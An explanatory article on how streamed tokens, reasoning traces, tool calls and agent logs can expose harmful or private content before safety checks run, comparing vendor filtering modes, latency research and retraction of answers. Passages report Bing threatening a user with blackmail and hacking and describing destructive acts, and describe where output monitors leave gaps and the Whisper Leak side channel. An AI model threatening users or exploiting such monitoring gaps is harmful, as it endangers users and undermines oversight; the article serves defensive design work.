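# Safety risks in intermediate drafts, streamed tokens and hidden reasoning

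## What a model produces before its response is checked

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build chat assistants and other services around these models and usually add safety checks, which are separate programs, often smaller models, that read the input or output and block whatever breaks the service's rules. A final check judges the complete response. By the time it runs, the model has already produced a good deal of other material, and some of it has often reached a user's screen, another company's software or a stored record. Engineers and researchers disagree about how much of this material a service should hold back and what drawbacks it should accept to do so.

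### Tokens and streaming

Models generate text in tokens, each of which can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token in English averages about four characters, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words.

The model produces tokens one at a time. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a response of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ. At step i, the model generates tᵢ from the user's prompt and the tokens it has already written, t₁ to tᵢ₋₁. A model of this kind never changes an earlier token, so it can correct itself only by writing more. Until the last token is generated, a check can read only the part of the response written so far, which papers call a prefix.

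By default, OpenAI's API generates the whole output before sending it in one reply, so long outputs mean long waits. OpenAI's *Streaming responses* explains that developers can instead turn on streaming, which makes the server send each piece over an open connection while the model is still writing. In OpenAI's example, a joke arrives in twelve pieces. After six, the user has read "Why don't scientists trust atoms?" but not the punch line. A check run at that point would cover only the question, and OpenAI warns developers that partial answers may be harder to evaluate.

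### Reasoning trace, reasoning summary and answer

Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate it token by token, like the rest of their output, and OpenAI puts its length at anywhere from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, a model uses the trace to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail. Because the trace is meant for this work, it normally contains things that the answer leaves out.

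Developers and users usually see a reasoning summary, which is a shorter, rewritten account, instead of the raw trace. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, no setting returns the raw trace, and many of the company's models provide a summary only if the developer requests it. OpenAI also withholds the trace and supplies a summary only on request. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* covers about a dozen providers and access routes. The LiteLLM software passes their reasoning to applications in a field separate from the answer, and whether that field holds a trace or a summary depends on the provider. Anyone who runs an openly released model on their own machines can read the whole trace.

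The answer is the text that the model addresses to the user after it finishes reasoning. A summary of the reasoning can reach the application before the answer begins. In one of Anthropic's examples, the question is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the streamed summary shows the divisions and the result, 21, before the first word of the answer. This is harmless for arithmetic, but a summary containing something that the answer will withhold can arrive first in the same way.

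Models also write short progress notes as ordinary visible text between stretches of reasoning. OpenAI has developers label these notes "commentary" to distinguish them from the "final_answer", and warns that software that drops the label may treat a progress note as the finished answer. The separation between kinds of text also depends partly on the model's own formatting. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 can occasionally put internal tags in its visible output when its reasoning is switched off.

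### Where a check can sit

A service can check the user's request before the model writes anything. It can also check the response, either while the model is writing it, which Li and colleagues call partial detection, or once it is complete, which they call full detection.

Agents, which are models that software runs in a loop with access to tools, need more checks. A tool call is a model's structured request for software to do something, such as search, send a message or make a payment. Microsoft lets developers on its Foundry platform place checks at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool points apply only to agents, and Microsoft still labels them a preview. None of the four points covers the reasoning trace, and developers have to switch on the check at each point. In Microsoft's example, a developer has set an agent to scan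 for violence in only the user's message and the final output, so the agent's tool calls and the content they carry are not scanned.

Some checks do not block a model's output. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the company's systems monitor GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour asynchronously, meaning alongside the model's work, and raise alerts when they find it. Developers can also request moderation scores from OpenAI with a response, but the scores arrive only after the full output is available, even if the user has been reading the text as it streamed.

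### One request, from first token to stored log

In an invented case, a company gives its managers an office assistant, an agent that runs on an outside provider's model. Priya leads a team of twelve. One of them, Daniel, will be away in May for back surgery, and company rules let Priya know the dates but not the reason. She asks the assistant to put Daniel's leave in the team calendar and to suggest how to tell the others. The assistant has one tool that reads leave records and another that creates calendar events. It streams text to Priya's screen, and its only safety check looks for private information in the complete answer.

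Priya's request is harmless and would have passed a check. The model first generates a reasoning trace, which includes a note that it must look up the dates. The trace stays on the provider's servers. The assistant's software receives an encrypted copy to send back on the next turn, and a summary if the developer asked for one.

Next the model writes a tool call for the leave record. In a stream, a call arrives in fragments like any other text. Anthropic's *Streaming messages* gives an example in which the argument of a weather query arrives as "San", then "Francisc", then "o,". The model cannot run the tool itself. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes how the application sends a request with a list of tools, receives a call, runs the code itself, and sends the result back in a second request. The model then returns either a final response or more calls. Here the result is a leave record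 with the dates, 4 to 22 May, and the words "back surgery".

The model now writes in a progress note that Daniel is out from 4 to 22 May for back surgery and that it is adding his absence to the calendar. Priya reads the note immediately.

The second tool call creates an event titled "Daniel away (surgery)" and invites the whole team. The calendar software sends the invitations well before the run ends. This is a side effect, a change that a tool call makes in the outside world. According to Anthropic, its agent software executes a tool as soon as the message containing the call is complete, then starts the next turn, and returns the final result last. A tool can start even earlier with the feature described in OpenAI's *Async tool calling*, which lets the application start a job when the complete call arrives, while the rest of the response is still coming in.

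The model now writes its answer. In its reasoning, the model notes that the cause of the leave is private, and it suggests the wording "Daniel will be on leave from 4 to 22 May; please bring urgent questions to me." The final check correctly finds nothing private in the answer and passes it. But the surgery has already appeared on Priya's screen and in twelve calendars. It is also in the reasoning trace, which makes it a hidden leak, meaning protected information that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer.

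The agent log also stores what a model produces before its response is checked. Software writes this log during the run, recording prompts, drafts, reasoning, messages and tool calls. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes the company's version, a log that is on by default in its toolkit for building agents and records model outputs and tool calls. Developers can send such logs to an outside monitoring service, and Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud* explains how. *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*, the documentation for a widely compatible logging add-on, notes that the add-on stores prompts and completions by default and that these may contain highly sensitive user data. When several agents work together, the log can also include their messages to one another.

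| Item | When it leaves the model | Who can read it, besides the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | From the first token | Nobody, if the provider returns only an encrypted copy |
| Reasoning summary | Before the answer starts | The application's developer; Priya, if the application displays it |
| Progress note | Between the two tool calls | Priya and the developer |
| Calendar call | Once its arguments are complete | The developer, the calendar company and everyone on the team |
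| Log entry | Throughout the run | The developer's engineers and any monitoring service they use |
| Answer | Last | Priya and the developer |

The provider's systems process every item in the table, and its internal rules determine which staff may look at them. Encryption protects the trace from other readers. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his disk. He found a 600-character signature instead of the reasoning text, and he points out that Anthropic holds the key. Anthropic encrypts reasoning at least partly because it can contain private information, which a shared or leaked transcript would otherwise expose, as the company's *Preserved thinking* explains. But the progress note and the calendar call are stored next to that signature in plain text.

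The table does not include someone watching the network. The connection is normally encrypted, so that person cannot read the words. But streaming sends the response as many small events, so they can observe a pattern of sizes and timings that a single reply would not produce.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the amount of text or time between the release of something harmful and the check that stops it. Suppose a streamed response runs to 600 tokens, the harmful part begins after token 100, the model writes 50 tokens a second and the final check takes one second. If the service shows text as the model writes it (immediate release), the user sees 500 tokens of the harmful part, about 375 words, and has up to 11 seconds to read them before the check can act. If the service holds the text in a buffer until it passes the check (held release), the window is zero, but every user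 waits 13 seconds for the first word. Li and colleagues likewise write that a service that checks the complete output either shows users harmful text before withdrawing it or delays the response.

That calculation covers only the answer. Holding Priya's answer for 13 seconds would not have stopped the calendar invitations, because they went out by another route. The final check doesn't cover the trace, the call or the log either, so they stay unchecked indefinitely.

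A developer could widen the final check to cover everything the run produced, but it would find the surgery only after the team had received the invitations. Moving the wider check earlier doesn't work either. The model needs the leave record to write its answer, so the look-up must run before a complete response exists. For any agent whose answer depends on what a tool returns, a check on the complete response comes after at least one tool call, however fast the check is.

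### Where the positions part

There are three main positions on how to handle the visible text: show it immediately and withdraw it if it fails a check, hold it until it passes a check, or judge it as the model writes, using a streaming detector (a classifier built for partial answers). Some people would hide the reasoning trace and leave it alone, while others would check it like any other output. People who hold these different positions disagree on four questions.

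The length of the exposure window depends partly on how early a check can recognise harm. If the opening of a harmful response usually reveals the harm, a streaming detector can keep the window short. If the harm often depends on a last step, a detector that judges early will either miss cases or have a high false alarm rate, meaning that it wrongly stops a large share of harmless responses.

Holding a response until it has been checked delays every user, most of whom asked for something harmless. A thirteen-second silence would ruin a spoken conversation but make no difference to a report that someone will read the next morning.

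The positions also rest on different views of what a service can undo. It can retract text by removing it from the screen, but the user may have already read or copied it. Priya can cancel the calendar event, but her colleagues will still know about the surgery. A payment may be harder to reverse than displayed text or a calendar event.

The last disagreement is over whether to filter reasoning traces or leave them as the model wrote them. A trace can contain content the model was supposed to withhold from its answer, which is a reason to filter it. But developers read traces to find out how a model reached a decision, and filtering could remove that evidence.

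## Showing text at once or holding it until it is checked

Most large vendors let developers choose between immediate release, where users see text before it is checked, and held release, where the text is checked first. The vendors' own opinions therefore show mainly in their default settings and their warnings to developers.

### The case for showing text at once

The main argument for immediate release is the wait. According to Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a response takes

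total time = time to first token + (time between tokens × number of tokens).

Streaming doesn't change this total. If a model takes half a second to start, the 600-token answer from the earlier example takes 12.5 seconds either way, but with streaming the user can start reading after half a second. A user who sees from the first line that the model has misunderstood can also stop it and rephrase.

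NVIDIA timed 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o using NeMo Guardrails, its toolkit for putting checks around a model. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that the first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. The longest wait was 0.93 seconds with streaming and 7.42 seconds without. The test was small and the timing script very basic, but the gap is about what the formula predicts. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* adds that the wait gets worse in applications that call several models before they answer.

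Streaming also helps avoid timeouts. Software between the user and the model often ends a call when no data has arrived for too long, and Microsoft recommends streaming partly because it keeps data moving during a long response.

Defenders of immediate release can also argue that nearly all answers are harmless, so holding text until it is checked makes many people wait in order to protect a few. With immediate release, the service can still check the request before the model starts, and it checks the output as the answer streams.

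A late check may also help more than expected, because models write much faster than people read. At 50 tokens a second, a model produces about 37 words a second, while a person reads perhaps four. If a check catches a violation five seconds late, about 190 words are on the screen and the user has read about 20. Clearing the screen then keeps most of the harmful text unread, provided the reader is a person and the application actually clears it.

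### The case for holding it

Neither of those conditions is safe to assume. The reader may be another program, which reads all 190 words as soon as they arrive. And the company that runs the check often doesn't control the screen. When a NeMo check blocks text that has already been sent, the toolkit adds an error message to the stream, and NVIDIA leaves it to the developer to handle that message. If the developer hasn't written code to do so, the stream stops and the harmful text stays on the screen.

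In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a check that reads an answer in sentence-sized pieces and releases each piece once it passes. They hold text back until then because they believe released text can't be recalled, even if the application later changes what is on the screen.

Holding text also lets a service repair an answer instead of stopping it. If a response contains a customer's phone number, the service can replace the digits with a placeholder before sending the response.

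The delay from holding text should also shrink as models get faster. Writing 160 tokens takes 3.2 seconds at 50 tokens a second but only half a second at 320, the highest speed that Yu and colleagues consider. Speed doesn't help immediate release in the same way, because if a check lags 1,000 characters behind the text, the user still sees the same 190 words before they are checked, only sooner.

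Microsoft lists sentiment analysis, translation and content generation as jobs where streaming is less important, because people running them in bulk care only about the finished result. For these jobs, a developer loses little by holding the output until it passes a final check.

### Microsoft's two filters

Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes two ways to stream text from Azure OpenAI, a service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. By default, the service collects text in a buffer, runs its classifiers on it, and either sends it to the user or blocks it and returns an error. It repeats this until the answer ends. The user gets the answer in chunks and never sees a chunk that fails, but earlier chunks that passed are already on the screen.

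By default, the service completes the request without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The only sign is an error in one field of the response, which a developer could easily miss. So a developer who needs every answer checked has to hold the text a second time in the application and inspect that field before showing it.

The alternative is Microsoft's asynchronous filter, which is immediate release. The service sends each token as the model writes it and sends the results of the checks separately, in messages that contain no new text. Three numbers in each message tell the application what the result covers:

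- The start offset and the end offset mark the stretch of text that the result is about.
- The check offset marks how far the service has finished all its checks.

All three are measured in characters from the beginning of the prompt. If the filter finds a violation, it stops the stream, and Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At four characters per token, that is about 250 tokens, or five seconds of output at 50 tokens a second.

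In one of Microsoft's sample streams, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the service starts sending them. It then reports no hate, self-harm, sexual content or violence in characters 65 to 1,056. The next message reports that the same characters contain protected material, and ends the stream. By then the service has sent up to 991 characters of the answer.

An application would have been wrong to treat the first of those two results as clearance. The check offset was still at 65 because the copyright check hadn't returned a result yet, even though the start and end offsets made it look as if the service had finished with the whole stretch. A developer who wants to know what has passed needs to follow the check offset.

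Timing also matters at the end of an answer. In another sample, the user asks "What is color?" and the answer is harmless, but the last result arrives after the marker that signals the model has stopped. An application that closes the connection at that marker never receives that result.

Many answers are also shorter than the 1,000-character window. An answer of 160 tokens has about 640 characters, so the user can have all of it before the signal is due. For answers this short, the asynchronous filter guarantees no more protection than a final check run after the user has seen everything.

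Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over what the models write, but it warns that material the asynchronous filter flags only after release may not qualify. A developer who chooses immediate release may therefore take on a legal risk that Microsoft would otherwise carry. This is one of the few cases where a vendor attaches a specific consequence to showing text before it is checked.

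Microsoft was more cautious about this mode at first. *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) described it as a feature for "approved, trusted customers" who had to apply. Microsoft later announced that all customers could use it (*What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*).

Some developers probably turn on asynchronous filtering without thinking much about safety. AI SDK, a popular programming toolkit, has a troubleshooting page called *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* for people whose Azure output arrives slowly and in big chunks. This happens because the default filter holds each chunk of text until it is checked. Users have reported fixing it by switching the filter from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter".

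### Amazon, NVIDIA and OpenAI

Amazon's Bedrock service, which gives developers access to models from several companies, also holds text by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In synchronous mode, the default, Bedrock buffers one or more chunks and scans them before sending them to the user. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background. If a scan finds something inappropriate, Bedrock blocks the chunks that follow, but the user keeps the ones already sent.

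AWS warns that Bedrock can't mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode. If the developer of an application like Priya's office assistant relied on masking to keep medical details out of progress notes, changing one setting to make the text appear sooner would remove that protection.

By contrast, NVIDIA's NeMo leaves checks on streamed output off until the developer enables them. Once they are on, NeMo sends text to the user first and checks it afterwards. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* lists a default chunk size of 200 tokens. Each check also rereads the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so the second check covers tokens 151 to 400.

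The overlap is meant to catch harmful passages that cross a boundary between checks. If one runs from token 180 to token 230, the first check covers only 21 of its tokens and may well pass them, but the second covers all 51. Any passage of up to 51 tokens falls completely inside at least one check. However, every check after the first has to process 250 tokens to cover 200 new ones.

However, the overlap doesn't retract text that has already been sent. Even if the developer sets NeMo to check before sending, the first 21 tokens of that passage go out with the first chunk, before the rest has been checked. The 50-token overlap is also only about 38 words long. If an answer names Daniel at token 10 and says at token 230 that "he" is having surgery, none of these checks covers the name and the surgery together, but a final check of the whole answer would.

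Larger chunks reduce this problem but delay the output. NVIDIA suggests chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as looking for invented facts, and 128 tokens where speed matters more. It warns that checks on smaller chunks can miss violations spread over several of them.

NVIDIA describes "text first" in two different ways. In the configuration guide, NeMo waits until it has 200 tokens, sends them all, and then runs the check. In the blog post, it sends each token as soon as the model writes it and saves a copy for the check. At 50 tokens a second, the user would wait four seconds for the first word in the first version and almost no time in the second. NVIDIA's own timings fit the blog post better, because the model would have had to write about 365 tokens a second to fill a 200-token chunk in 0.55 seconds.

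The blog post is less reliable about safety. In it, NVIDIA claims that checking chunk by chunk ensures that partial answers "don't expose unsafe content". With the default setting this is false, because objectionable text may already have reached the user when a check blocks it, as NVIDIA warns in the same post.

OpenAI Guardrails, a library of checks that developers can add to their own applications, has no chunked mode. By default, it finishes every check before showing any output. If the developer turns streaming on, the checks on the request still run first, but the answer goes straight to the user while the output checks run in parallel. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends the default where compliance is critical and streaming for low-risk applications where speed matters. It warns that with streaming, violating text "may briefly appear".

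### How many seconds holding costs

Yu and colleagues give formulas for the delay that different checking methods add. Let N be the number of tokens in the response, v the number of tokens the model writes per second, M the number of chunks, and D the time one check takes. Writing the response takes N/v seconds. The complete answer is then available after:

- N/v + D, if one check runs at the end;
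- N/v + M × D, if the model stops writing during every check;
- N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D, if the model keeps writing the next chunk while the service checks the last one.

Here Δ is how much longer a check takes than writing the next chunk. Writing a chunk takes (N/M)/v seconds, so Δ = D − (N/M)/v, or zero if the check finishes first.

In the test data, an average response has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a check takes 36 milliseconds. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, writing the response takes 3.2 seconds and writing one ten-token chunk takes 200 milliseconds. Checking is much faster than writing a chunk, so Δ is zero.

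| Method | First text appears | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 0.02 s | 3.20 s |
| Hold each chunk, keep writing during checks | 0.24 s | 3.24 s |
| Hold each chunk, stop writing during checks | 0.24 s | 3.78 s |
| Hold the whole response | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |

These figures exclude the time a model needs to start. Nearly all of the remaining delay in held release comes from waiting for the model to write, since the check itself adds only 0.04 seconds. Holding the text in small pieces therefore removes most of the delay, and a user would have trouble telling a 0.24-second start from immediate release.

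If NeMo holds large chunks of 200 tokens, the first text of a long answer appears after four seconds plus the time for the check, and a new block follows every four seconds. A typical short answer of 160 tokens never fills the first chunk. NVIDIA says that NeMo's buffer releases whatever is left when the stream ends. The short answer therefore appears all at once, just as it would if NeMo held the whole answer, and this takes 3.24 seconds if the check is as fast as SentGuard's.

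The low figures for small chunks depend on a fast check. Yu and colleagues obtained their results by replaying responses as simulated streams, with a fairly small checking model. Microsoft estimates that its own checks in Foundry take 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run. At 100 milliseconds each, 16 checks would add 1.6 seconds if the service stopped writing for each one. If it kept writing, they would add only 0.1 seconds, because each check would finish within the 0.2 seconds it takes to write the next chunk.

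The ranking reverses if each check is slow and takes one second, as the final check did in the earlier 600-token example. Each check would then take 0.8 seconds longer than generating the next chunk, so releasing the 160-token answer in small pieces would take 3.2 + 15 × 0.8 + 1 = 16.2 seconds. Holding the whole response and checking it once would take 4.2 seconds.

Larger chunks can prevent a backlog when checks run one at a time, as long as each chunk takes at least as long to write as the previous one takes to check. The first text appears only after one chunk has been written and checked, so the delay is at least twice the duration of a check. With a one-second check and a model writing 50 tokens a second, chunks must be at least 50 tokens long, and the first text appears after at least two seconds. Developers can use this to work out how much delay a slower, more careful check would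 add.

The chunks in SentGuard are also often shorter than full sentences. They average ten tokens, or seven or eight words, because the software splits responses at commas as well as full stops. With full sentences of 20 tokens, the first text would appear after 0.44 seconds, which is still quick. But the table doesn't measure whether a check works on only the first eight words of a text. When harm emerges only near the end, holding small pieces may protect users little better than releasing text immediately.

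### What the wait does to users

Vendors tend to assume that every second of delay hurts. Researchers have started to test this, and their results are more mixed.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with a chat assistant. The first word of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest then streamed at 25 tokens a second. The delay made no difference to how people used the assistant, for example how many prompts they sent, but people who waited only 2 seconds found the answers less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer. Many participants took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though the longest waits made some frustrated or doubtful about its reliability.

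This is close to what happens when a service holds an answer, checks it and then streams it. But the participants had tasks to finish and couldn't just leave, so the experiment may understate the harm a delay does in ordinary use.

In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and are free to leave. Congestion at the model providers, which was unrelated to the questions, slowed some answers. Each doubling of the wait for the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, and most of the loss came from the slowest fifth of waits. The base rate was a little over 20 percent, so the effect is modest. They found the same tendency in about 4.4 million ChatGPT replies.

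Chen and colleagues' other main result is that voters preferred the same text when it streamed. When a visitor to compar:IA entered a prompt that a model had already answered, the site sometimes streamed a new answer and sometimes showed a stored one all at once. This let the researchers compare votes on 265 texts that were shown both ways. Excluding ties, these texts won 57% of their votes when they streamed and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters also called the instant versions superficial or incorrect more often.

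That is a problem for services that hold a whole response and then display it in one block. None of the stored answers in the study came after a long wait, so people might judge a block of text more favorably if the model had visibly taken time over it. But a service can easily avoid the risk by checking the full text before displaying it gradually at a comfortable speed. Users read more slowly than the text appears, so the gradual display adds almost no time and doesn't reduce safety.

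Chunked release has its own drawback, since pauses continue throughout the answer. *QoNext* (2025), a project on how people experience AI services, lists real-time safety filtering as one cause of uneven delivery. It describes a test with pauses of 3, 5 and 7 seconds at different points in a response. The four-second gaps between 200-token chunks would fall within that range.

People are least patient in spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked with virtual characters that replied at different speeds. Thirty-one liked the character with a 1.5-second delay best, and 33 disliked the one with a 6.5-second delay. Chance would give 18 in each case. Longer delays also lowered people's trust and willingness to continue.

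Together, these studies give little reason to avoid a delay of a quarter of a second, or even of two or three seconds in a text chat. They do give reason to avoid holding a long answer until all of it is checked, since that can leave the user waiting 13 seconds, and attention starts to drift after about ten by a long-standing rule of thumb that Tan and colleagues cite. The evidence against holding speech is stronger.

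### What packet sizes give away

Sending text in batches also limits what someone watching the network can learn from the sizes and timings of encrypted packets. In 2025, Microsoft researchers described an attack called Whisper Leak, in which a program trained on these patterns can often tell whether a conversation is about a particular topic without decrypting it. An internet provider, or someone on the same wireless network, could collect the patterns. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding filler of random length to the streamed pieces, which makes packet size a poorer guide to the text inside. Batching tokens also helps, because it gives the observer fewer and less detailed measurements, but neither defence removes the signal completely. Held release batches text as a side effect. If a 160-token answer arrives in one block, an observer can learn roughly its length and how long it took,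 but not the 16 sizes and the gaps between them that streaming it in 16 pieces would reveal. Since filler also works with immediate release, the leak is only a minor reason to hold text.

### Holding only what looks risky

A service can stream text to some users and hold it back for others. OpenAI normally streams answers straight away, but if a user seems to be breaking its rules, it may hold back the stream while it runs additional checks. The company suggests that developers show a loading spinner during this delay. If the response passes, streaming begins as usual, and if it fails, the user sees no tokens.

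This is the mildest of several measures that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If a developer's organisation repeatedly sends high-risk ones, OpenAI returns errors, sends a warning email and may eventually cut off access, usually after seven days. To avoid punishing a whole organisation for one person's requests, OpenAI asks developers to send a stable code for each end user, with any email address or user name scrambled. It can then delay or block only the user responsible.

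OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes similar checks for ChatGPT, the API and its coding agent Codex. Some requests in these two fields take longer because an automated check runs before the response is returned. If the check finds a problem, the product may not return the content. OpenAI tells users that a notice about an additional check doesn't by itself mean they have broken any rules.

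Holding only the responses that trigger a check can keep the average delay short. If a service held one response in a hundred for 13 seconds, the average delay over all responses would be 0.13 seconds, and the other 99 users would notice nothing. (These figures are invented, since OpenAI doesn't give its own.) A harmless request that triggers the check is delayed by only a few seconds, so OpenAI can run the check on weak suspicion. A false alarm that gets an individual user code blocked is much more serious, because OpenAI says it can't currently unblock it.

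The average delay understates the effect on some users, though, because delays fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as biologists and security engineers. Some of them will encounter the check many times a day.

The larger limitation is that the service has to predict the risk before the model answers. That is reasonable for biology and hacking, where dangerous answers usually follow a recognisable kind of question or go to a user with a suspicious history. It works badly when the harm comes from something the model adds to its answer. Priya's harmless request would not have triggered a hold, so the progress note about Daniel's surgery would still have streamed to her screen.

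## What a fragment can do and whether it can be taken back

The case for immediate release rests on two claims: that a fragment of a harmful answer does little damage, and that the service can take the fragment back. Each claim is true for only some kinds of harm.

### How much text a harm needs

A fragment of only a few words can cause harm. A slur, a home address or a sentence urging someone to hurt themselves does its damage as soon as the user reads it, whatever follows. In February 2023, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". The first four words were already a threat. In Priya's case, the private information was only two words, "back surgery".

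A shorter exposure window helps little with harms like these. A phone number takes about 12 characters, so about 80 would fit in Microsoft's window of about 1,000 characters, and eight would still fit in a window of 100.

Technical instructions are different because they become more useful as they get longer. A long procedure for making something dangerous often opens with background and a list of equipment, which a beginner can't do much with. A check that stops the answer there prevents most of the harm. But a single quantity or temperature may matter more than the rest of the page, and an expert who already knows the rest needs only that line.

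A fragment can also be worse than the whole answer. "Take ibuprofen for the pain, unless you are on blood thinners" is reasonable advice, but if the stream stops at the comma, the reader never sees the warning. Any check that can interrupt an answer can create a fragment like this, even from a harmless answer that it flagged by mistake.

Speech seems the hardest output to retract. A service can stop playback and discard queued audio, but it can't take back a sentence someone has already heard. People also tolerate delays least in spoken conversation, so holding back the whole answer before playing any of it is unattractive.

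However, people speak only about 2.5 words a second, so a late check has even more time than it does with text on a screen. The 600-token answer from the earlier example is 450 words long and would take three minutes to speak. If the final check finished after 13 seconds, the listener would have heard about 32 words. A service that turns written text into speech can do better by checking each sentence before speaking it. A 20-word sentence takes about half a second to write and eight seconds to speak, so a reasonably fast check would cause no pauses after the first sentence. This advantage disappears if the service generates sound no faster than it plays it.

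### Taking text back, step by step

Retracting text from a screen takes four steps. The company that runs the model controls only the first, which is sending a signal that ends the stream. The application then removes the text, puts a message in its place, and takes the withdrawn exchange out of the conversation history.

According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers have been able to interrupt a Claude model's answer while it is streaming since Claude 4. The stream then ends with the stop reason "refusal", and the same message gives a category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation. By then the developer's application has received the partial text and has probably displayed it.

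The signal is easy to miss because it arrives as a successful response. A developer who monitors only errors won't see it, and an application that doesn't check for it may present a partial answer as complete.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat the partial output as incomplete and discard it. The API supplies wording for the replacement message, which in one example explains that the request "could enable cyber harm". This is more informative than a generic apology, but it describes only the request and doesn't indicate whether anything in the discarded text was wrong.

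The conversation history needs cleaning because a chat application normally sends the earlier messages back to the model with each new request. If the history still contains the turn that triggered the refusal, the refusals will continue. Anthropic therefore requires developers to remove or rephrase that turn, or to clear the history entirely. Its sample code clears the history, which is simple but makes the user lose the context of the whole conversation over one answer. Some of those users will have done nothing wrong, since Anthropic warns that benign security work can also trigger the classifiers. The developer also pays for the interrupted answer, including the output already streamed.

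Alternatively, the developer can send the request to another Claude model. With what Anthropic calls server-side fallback, the API does this automatically within the same request, and what happens to the partial text then depends on whether the developer was streaming:

- Without streaming, the response leaves out the partial text, and the second model answers without seeing it.
- With streaming, the second model continues from the partial text on the same stream. In Anthropic's words, "nothing you have already received is invalidated".

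A streaming user may read an answer that one model started and another finished, with the text that preceded the refusal still on the screen. Anthropic tells developers to keep that text in the history they send back on the next turn, but they must drop the first model's reasoning and any unfinished calls to the application's own tools.

This arrangement makes sense for instructions. Anthropic sets its safeguards according to each model's capability, and a flagged request may go to a less capable model. If the danger lay in what the stronger model would have written next, the opening can stay. The arrangement makes much less sense for a harm that fits in a phrase, because that phrase may be in the opening. A developer worried about leaked personal details would do better to turn streaming off, or to remove the first model's text when the marker for the model change arrives.

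### Answers that appeared and then vanished

Users have watched several widely used chatbots retract answers. Roose (2023) described a two-hour conversation with Bing in the New York Times article *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. At least three times, the chatbot wrote an answer that was then replaced by a stock message such as "I am sorry, I don't know how to discuss this topic". When Roose asked to see the first of these answers again, the chatbot refused.

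He could still report what the retracted answers contained, though not their exact wording. His published transcript is word for word except at these points, where it has summaries in brackets. The first covers a list of destructive acts that included hacking and spreading propaganda. The second mentions a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes, and the third describes persuading bank employees to hand over customer data.

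Lazar also kept the wording. The threats disappeared from his chat, but he had made a screen recording, and he posted it on Twitter. Having the exact wording makes little difference to someone who receives a threat, because they will remember the gist anyway. It matters more for instructions, where the harm lies in details that few people could memorise in a few seconds. Retraction therefore works best when the answer is long and technical and the reader isn't recording.

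The Chinese company DeepSeek withdrew answers in the same way when its chatbot became popular abroad. In *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, published in Fortune, Meyer (2025) reported that the chatbot would start to write about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then delete the text and display "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope". It wrote whole paragraphs about the repression of the Uyghurs, then deleted them. The service was removing information that the Chinese government censors, so many readers would say the deletion did the harm. But a safety filter uses the same mechanism, and these companies are legally required to make it work.

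In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested five chatbots (Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen) in March 2025. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, five times each. To measure how much the chatbots released, they compared the data that reached their own computers with what the browser displayed.

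All five services sometimes sent part or all of an answer and then blocked it. DeepSeek's and Qwen's blocked answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so almost all the text had arrived before it was retracted. Kimi stopped earlier. Baidu-Chat sent the complete answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. In one example, Qwen was asked "Who is the leader of China?" and the user's computer received a complete two-sentence answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user was left with a content warning.

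The late checks were also inconsistent. Ablove and colleagues found 349 questions whose answers a service blocked at the output stage at least once, but only 29 whose answers it blocked there in all five runs. On other runs, the answer stayed up or the service stopped it at another stage. Checks on the question were far more consistent, presumably because the question stays the same while the model's answer varies. So even fully retracting one answer may achieve little, because the next user to ask the question may get an answer that stays on the screen.

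### What people keep in mind

Text can still affect a reader after it disappears from the screen. Psychologists have studied a similar phenomenon called the "continued-influence effect". *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* defines this as the influence that information still has on people's memory, reasoning and decisions after someone has explicitly retracted it as false.

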